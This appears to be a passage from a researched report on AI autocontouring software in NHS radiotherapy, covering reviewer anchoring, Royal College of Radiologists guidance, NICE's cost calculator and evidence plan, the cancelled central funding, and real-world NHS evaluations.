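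Court, Douglas and colleagues used a stronger design in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (2026). They put errors into 5 of 20 automated prostate plans and had five physicists review the plans, but the errors were in prescriptions and margins, not contours. There seems to be no similar test of organ contours with enough reviewers to give a reliable miss rate.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Assigning a mammogram to a category is a different task from checking a contour against a visible organ, so the effect may not be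 the same size in contouring. But in both this experiment and the Essen one, experience reduced the problem without removing it.

Loss of skill could make review weaker over time. NICE's experts expected staff to keep doing some editing on nearly every case, but moving an edge by a few millimetres gives much less practice than drawing an organ from scratch. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) in radiotherapy*, an advice note for the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine, Langmack and Lane argue that staff need contouring skills to test the software and take responsibility for what it produces. These skills also matter most in complex cases, where current systems are most likely to fail, according to *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*. Loss of skill is so far mainly a concern for the future, and NICE treats it as one, but it asks that staff develop and maintain their skills.

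### The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance

The fullest practical response is *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy*, published in November 2024 by the Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for the UK's clinical oncologists. Its main principle is that whoever approves an AI contour is ultimately responsible for its use. The approver is usually a clinical oncologist, but a department can delegate the task to a radiographer or dosimetrist. Staff have the same legal duties under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 when software draws the contours.

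*Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein, 2026) gives the later consensus recommendations of the college's working group. The recommendations keep this principle and conclude that approvers, because they carry the responsibility, need a good understanding of the software's risks and of how to assess its contours. That seems right, but responsibility alone is not enough. The Essen physicians knew their task was to correct the outlines and still left most of the error in place.

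Before using a product, a department should test it on its own patients, ideally with at least 20 cases for each clinical protocol. The cases should include difficult ones, such as very large or small patients and people with metal implants or previous surgery. The department then defines which structures, scans and patients the software may be used for. Twenty cases will reveal a common fault but often not a rare one. If the software fails badly in one patient in 100, a 20-case test has about an 82% chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of containing no such failure. The Royal College of Radiologists acknowledges this problem and relies on visual review of each patient's contours to catch rare failures.

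For that daily review, the college wants a fixed method:

- Check each structure in turn, on every slice and in all three planes, starting with the targets and the organs closest to them.
- Use display settings suited to the organ, since the wrong contrast can make bowel gas look like fat.
- Look for the software's known errors, which differ from human ones. Examples are a spinal cord outlined over the wrong length, holes in a structure and missing slices.
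- Edit only where the change will affect the treatment plan.

The last point is meant to prevent wasted effort, because clinicians may be tempted to edit a harmless contour just to make it look more like their own. The college also suggests using checklists and comparing the volume of each original AI contour with that of the version the clinician approved. If the two are almost always identical, the software may be very good or clinicians may not really be checking, so someone would still have to look at the scans.

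All this takes time, which will reduce the time savings that make the software attractive. The college says clinicians should have dedicated time for it in their job plans. The surest way to avoid anchoring would be to contour the patient by hand before looking at the AI version, but this would remove the savings entirely. The college instead recommends that clinicians deliberately contour some cases by hand to maintain their skills, and that trainees get the chance to do the same.

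Departments should also retest the software on a stored set of cases with known results, at least once a year and whenever the imaging system changes. A scanner upgrade can gradually worsen the contours, and reviewers who see the same small error every day may stop noticing it.

The college says departments should consider having information about AI available for patients who request it, but NICE goes further and says patients should be made aware.

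### Patients for whom the software may do worse

The software may do worse on people who differ from the patients in its training data. In 2023 NICE found no relevant published evidence on children and young people, or on people whose anatomy was atypical because of surgery. Its experts thought some training datasets contained too few scans of the female pelvis and of men with breast cancer. The scope in NICE's information pack also lists people with hip replacements, people with limited mobility who cannot lie in the usual position, and possible ethnic bias. These are mostly expert concerns rather than measured differences in accuracy.

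NICE asks companies to describe the patients in their training data, and hospitals to consider the risk of bias before choosing a product. It accepts that manual contouring may be more accurate for some people, but expects this to affect only how long contouring takes, not their care or outcomes. That expectation assumes that reviewers will fully correct a worse starting contour, which the Essen experiment gives some reason to doubt.

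For these patients it may therefore be safer not to start from the AI contour. The Royal College of Radiologists says departments should set exclusions based on their own tests, and gives artificial hips, pacemakers and previous surgery as possible examples. Manual contouring is also better when correcting the AI contour would take longer than starting again, or when a clinical trial defines an organ differently from the software. Departments should always keep a fully manual pathway available. If they decide who needs it before running the software, the clinician can draw the organs without first seeing the AI contour.

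## Costs, and evidence from NHS use since 2023

### Why there was no cost-effectiveness analysis

NICE normally compares what a treatment costs with how much longer or better it helps patients live. PenTAG explains in NICE's information pack that it could not do this for autocontouring because it found no published economic study of any of the eleven products, and the clinical studies had not measured quality of life or years of life gained. PenTAG also thought that patients would probably do equally well with either method, so the main benefit would be saving staff time.

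PenTAG considered a cost-minimisation analysis, which looks for the cheapest option when outcomes are equal, but could not compare the companies' prices on the same basis. Three companies gave only a price per patient, while others listed software, hardware and maintenance separately. Some prices excluded VAT, and for others the companies did not state whether it was included. The cost per patient also depended on how many patients a hospital treats. PenTAG instead listed the prices next to the published time savings and built a small spreadsheet, the cost offset calculator.

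Prices ranged from £4 to £50 per plan. NICE redacted most of the individual prices as commercially confidential, but published the £4 price of OSAIRIS, one of the two products it held back. The public therefore can't tell whether any of the other nine costs as little as £4.

### The break-even sum

The calculator needs the software's price per plan (p, in pounds), the minutes saved (t) and the hourly cost of whoever does the contouring (w). Then

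net cost per plan = p − (w × t / 60)

and the software pays for itself once t reaches 60p / w. In PenTAG's example, software costing £8 saves a registrar (a doctor training as a specialist) 30 minutes. At £52 an hour that time is worth £26, so the hospital gains £18 per plan.

NICE's examples use a band 7 radiographer, a fairly senior grade, at £65 an hour, or about £1.08 a minute. To break even, software at £4 per plan has to save this person about 4 minutes, and software at £50 has to save about 46 (NICE says around 47). The Guardian's *‘Ridiculous’ cuts to AI cancer tech funding in England could cost lives* (2025) gives a more typical price of around £10 to £15 per patient. The table applies the formula to several of the 2021 staff costs that PenTAG used.

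| Who does the contouring | Cost per hour | Minutes to save at £4 | At £15 | At £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band 4 radiography staff | £37 | 6 | 24 | 81 |
| Registrar | £52 | 5 | 17 | 58 |
| Band 6 radiographer | £54 | 4 | 17 | 56 |
| Band 7 radiographer | £65 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| Consultant (surgical rate) | £122 | 2 | 7 | 25 |

The studies that timed the whole job mostly found savings of around 12 minutes in routine work, worth £13 of a band 7 radiographer's time or £24 of a consultant's. Software at £10 to £15 would roughly break even if it saved a radiographer's time and would save money if it saved a consultant's. At £50, it would cost more than either's time was worth. NICE's committee concluded that the products were "likely to be cost saving or cost neutral", depending on price and time saved. This looks right for the cheaper products but doubtful for the most expensive, except in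 long cases such as head and neck cancer.

Band 7 may also be the wrong grade to assume. Surveys by the Royal College of Radiologists (*How long does contouring really take?*, 2024) found that consultants were involved in contouring organs at risk in 74% of cases. If consultants do much of the contouring, the software is easier to justify than NICE's examples suggest.

The calculator applies a single hourly rate, but the person who edits the AI contours may not be the person who used to draw contours by hand. For example, drawing might take 25 minutes and editing 10. If a consultant does both, the saving is about £30. It rises to £40 if a band 7 radiographer takes over the editing, but falls to less than £7 if the radiographer used to draw the organs and a consultant now edits them. If a consultant does both but needs 20 minutes to edit, only about £10 is left to pay for the software.

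The calculator also leaves out the staff time needed to test the software before use and after updates, unless the hospital adds it to the price. One of NICE's experts said their department had decided against these systems because they were not yet worth the expense. The hospital has to pay for the software, but the 12 minutes saved don't reduce its spending on salaries, so they are worth something only if staff use them for other work.

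NICE's *Artificial intelligence to speed up contouring in radiotherapy treatment planning*, the announcement of the draft guidance, multiplied the time saved per plan by 75,000 plans. Saving 3 minutes per plan gives 3,750 hours, 42 minutes gives 52,500 hours and 80 minutes gives 100,000 hours. The 42 minutes seems to be the midpoint between 3 and 80, not an average of study results. The total would reach 100,000 hours only if autocontouring saved as much time on every plan as it did in Radici's three head and neck cases. Saving 12 minutes per plan would give 15,000 hours.

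NICE did not estimate a national cost. Its *Resource impact summary report* (2023) cites a lack of robust data on current practice and gives hospitals a template for working out their own figures.

### The evidence generation plan

NICE's evidence generation plan sets out what the companies have to find out. It treats two gaps as essential, meaning that the committee can't recommend routine use until the companies fill them:

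- **Time and resource use.** This covers the total time for contouring, including review and editing, reported separately for each anatomical structure. It also covers the pay band of the reviewer and the cost of training, setting up and administering the software.
- **Acceptability of the contours.** Reviewers score how much editing was needed: 0 for none, 1 for minor, 2 for moderate and 3 for major. The companies should also collect staff opinions.

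Evidence on adverse effects of treatment, together with dosimetric analysis, would also strengthen a company's case but is not essential. The same is true of evidence on how well the software performs in parts of the body other than the head, neck and prostate, and in groups such as people with limited mobility or unusual anatomy.

This ranking does not match the guidance NICE published the same day, which lists the effect on radiation dose and the record of contouring errors and adverse events among five "key outcomes" that need more evidence. Under the plan, a company could meet every essential requirement without showing how its contours affect the dose.

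The plan also records what evidence each product already had in 2023. It lists nothing on adverse effects for any of the nine.

| Product | Time and resource use | Acceptability | Other body sites and groups | Study under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Rad Companion | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| ART-Plan | None | None | None | Yes |
| DLCExpert | Yes | Yes | Limited | No |
| INTContour | None | Yes | None | No |
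| Limbus Contour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MIM Contour ProtégéAI | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| MRCAT Prostate | None | None | None | No |
| MVision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RayStation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MRCAT Prostate has no relevant evidence under any heading and no study under way, yet NICE allowed its use on the same terms as the other products. Kuisma's study measured only overlap with manual contours, which is presumably why it does not count as evidence of acceptability. The entry for RayStation seems to overstate its evidence, since NICE's guidance does not list it among the products with time data.

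To fill the gaps, NICE suggests a before-and-after study, in which a department records its contouring times, staff grades and patients before it starts using the software and again afterwards. One centre is enough, though several would be better. Training and set-up should be finished before the second round of recording, so that the slow early weeks don't distort the results. PenTAG had preferred a stronger design, a cluster randomised trial, which would randomly assign whole groups such as departments to AI or usual practice, and proposed a before-and-after study only as a fallback.

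The companies had six months from publication to confirm their agreements to produce the evidence. They must report every year and promptly tell NICE about new safety concerns, significant changes to the software and any serious risk to the data collection. If the work runs late, they can arrange an extension, but NICE may withdraw the guidance because of delays.

Funding for the studies was less certain. The plan mentions a competition for government support, "pending business case approval", and lists finding research money and staff to collect data among the likely obstacles. The national radiotherapy dataset could have supplied some of the figures, but NICE expected that adapting it might take up to two of the three years available.

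### Central funding and its cancellation

On 21 May 2024 the government announced £15.5 million to bring the technology to every NHS radiotherapy department in England. In its press release, *AI technology to help cut cancer waiting lists*, it promised that the rollout would begin within weeks. The Guardian reported that the money was to cover three years and that work continued after the July general election, with webinars and follow-up calls for departments in September. Some of the 51 trusts that provide radiotherapy began using the software early because they believed the funding was secure.

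In February 2025 NHS England cancelled central funding for AI autocontouring. In an email seen by The Guardian, a deputy director blamed "a need to further prioritise limited investment". When the newspaper reported this on 31 March, the Department of Health said that "funding has not been cut" and pointed to £70 million for replacing old radiotherapy machines, but did not directly address the autocontouring decision.

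In a briefing that March, the Royal College of Radiologists (2025) asked for £15 million to £20 million of central funding in the next spending review. It argued that a national buyer could negotiate better prices and that patients at every hospital would have access to the software. It wanted the money to cover licences, testing, monitoring and a national team of advisers. The college put the shortage of clinical oncologists at 15%, and in 2024 only 38% of patients starting radiotherapy did so within two months of an urgent referral, against a target of 85%. One radiotherapy manager told The Guardian that a planning clinic could handle four patients with the software and two without it.

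Some of the other claims were weaker. The charity Radiotherapy UK calculated that the cut would add as many as 500,000 days to waits for breast, prostate and lung cancer. The Guardian reports that AI contouring can shorten waits by more than five days for breast cancer, up to nine for prostate and three for lung. Multiplying those figures by a year's treatment courses in England gives about 440,000 days, so the charity probably calculated its figure in a similar way. If so, the estimate depends on nearly every patient getting the full benefit and no hospital paying for the software itself.

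In the college's census of late 2024, 63% of cancer centres had deployed AI tools within the past year, mostly for autocontouring. The case for a national programme is weaker because many hospitals already had the software and because there is no cost-effectiveness analysis. Many heads of service reported benefits, but some centres found none, which the college thinks could be due to cheaper tools, too little training or poor links with existing IT. A national programme might fix some of these problems and help trusts that struggle to afford even good-value software.

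### Evidence from NHS departments

The claim of up to nine days also appears in the college's briefing, which cites an audit of the time from CT scan to completed plan. "Up to" means that nine days was the best result, not the typical one. The briefing does not give the number of patients or explain how the audit allowed for other changes in the departments.

The largest NHS study, *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, found no such gain. NHS England commissioned it from King's Technology Evaluation Centre in London. In its plan, NICE expected the study to finish by June 2024, but the results came out in May 2026. The researchers collected dates from the records of 626 patients in eight departments, 399 with AI contours and 227 with manual ones. They measured time in days rather than minutes to find out whether patients moved through the whole process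 faster.

| Median time | AI contours | Manual contours |
|---|---|---|
| Contouring, start to finish | 0 days | 3 days |
| Review of contours, start to finish | 3 days | 1 day |
| Planning scan to end of review | 7 days | 7 days |
| Planning scan to first treatment | 17 days | 15 days |

The contours were ready on the day of the scan but were reviewed later, often because departments had booked review sessions at regular intervals. The time from scan to the end of review was therefore similar in the two groups. The two-day difference in time to treatment was not statistically significant, so the software does not seem to have delayed treatment either.

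Autocontouring may have benefits besides faster treatment. Clinical oncologists had drawn 86% of the manual contours, so the software spared them a lot of drawing, although the study doesn't show how many minutes this saved. *Evaluating the Impact of Implementing AI-Assisted Contouring on Radiotherapy Staff and Workflows* describes a project in which the King's researchers also interviewed 32 staff in five departments. According to HospiMedica's *Radiotherapy Professionals Embrace AI as a Clinical Support Tool* (2026), interviewees said they spent the time saved on complex plans, research, improving the service and more personal care. These are recollections, but they suggest that staff put the time to use.

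No department adopted AI during the study, so the King's researchers could not make the before-and-after comparison they preferred. Instead, they used older manual cases from departments that had since switched to AI, and cases from two departments that supplied only manual data. Their statistical adjustment also calls for caution, because the published coefficient for the pandemic's effect on contouring time is 26 million, which can't be a sensible estimate. The paper also pools three products (AI-Rad Companion, Limbus Contour and MVision) without comparing them, which is a bigger problem for NICE's purposes. The plan had also listed a study under way for ART-Plan and RayStation, but neither appears among the products the departments were using.

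*Evaluating AI-Assisted Contouring in NHS Radiotherapy* (Dobson, Thomas and Guerro Urbano, 2026) compared how long contouring tasks took at Guy's Cancer in London before and after the department introduced AI. The study, presented at the congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO), used eleven months of timestamps from the department's software. Prostate cases became modestly faster, by 0.17 to 0.27 standard deviations, so the times before and after still overlapped heavily. The difference for gynaecological cases was smaller and could have been due to chance.

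For prostate cancer, Dobson and colleagues put the total saving at about three hours of clinicians' time a week, or 9% of their planning workload. At the consultant rate in the table above, that time is worth about £370, enough to pay for 24 plans at £15 or seven at £50. They excluded tasks recorded as taking no time or more than 300 minutes, since these probably reflected interruptions or incomplete records. Excluding them was reasonable, but the need to do so shows that such timestamps are only a rough measure of time spent.

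### What before-and-after data cannot show

A before-and-after study can show that contouring got faster but not, on its own, that the software was the cause. Departments were also recovering from the pandemic, short of staff and adjusting to new waiting-time standards that began in October 2023, and any of these could change how long a task takes. It would help to compare the same period in departments that had not adopted the software, but these are getting harder to find, as are departments that can still record times from before adoption.

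The software and its users also keep changing. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (2025) followed 1,255 patients at one institution for 18 months after it introduced AI contours. The share of organ contours that staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%. The audit linked changes in editing to new model versions, changes in local contouring practice and staff no longer correcting harmless errors. A single before-and-after comparison would not have separated these factors.

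NICE's 0 to 3 scale has a similar problem, because a score of 0 can mean either a correct contour or a missed error. It also has no score for a contour so poor that starting again would be quicker, a limitation the King's researchers noted in their own four-point scale.

Saving minutes on one task may not shorten the wait for treatment. *Optimising the breast radiotherapy planning pathway* (Etheridge, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis at a cancer centre in Swansea, which found that only 1% to 2% of the time in the breast radiotherapy pathway was useful work. In a pathway like that, faster contouring alone would hardly change when treatment starts. To start treatment sooner, the department would have to reduce the waiting between tasks, as the booked review sessions in the King's study also suggest.

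### Where the guidance stands

NICE set no date for its recommendation to lapse, so permission to use the software did not automatically end with the evidence period in September 2026. It is less clear when the review is due. In the guidance, NICE says it will review its recommendations "within 3 years, or sooner", which would make the review overdue. But in the plan, NICE says the developers should submit their evidence after the three years, and that it will review the evidence then.

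NICE still listed the guidance on its website on 5 May 2026. As of early December 2026, NICE does not seem to have announced the outcome of a review, and it is unclear whether any company has asked for an extension.

Mirada Medical, the maker of DLCExpert, has left the market, and several departments in the King's study had been replacing its software with other tools. DLCExpert was one of the most studied of the nine products, so a good part of the research NICE relied on in 2023 is about software that hospitals are now giving up.
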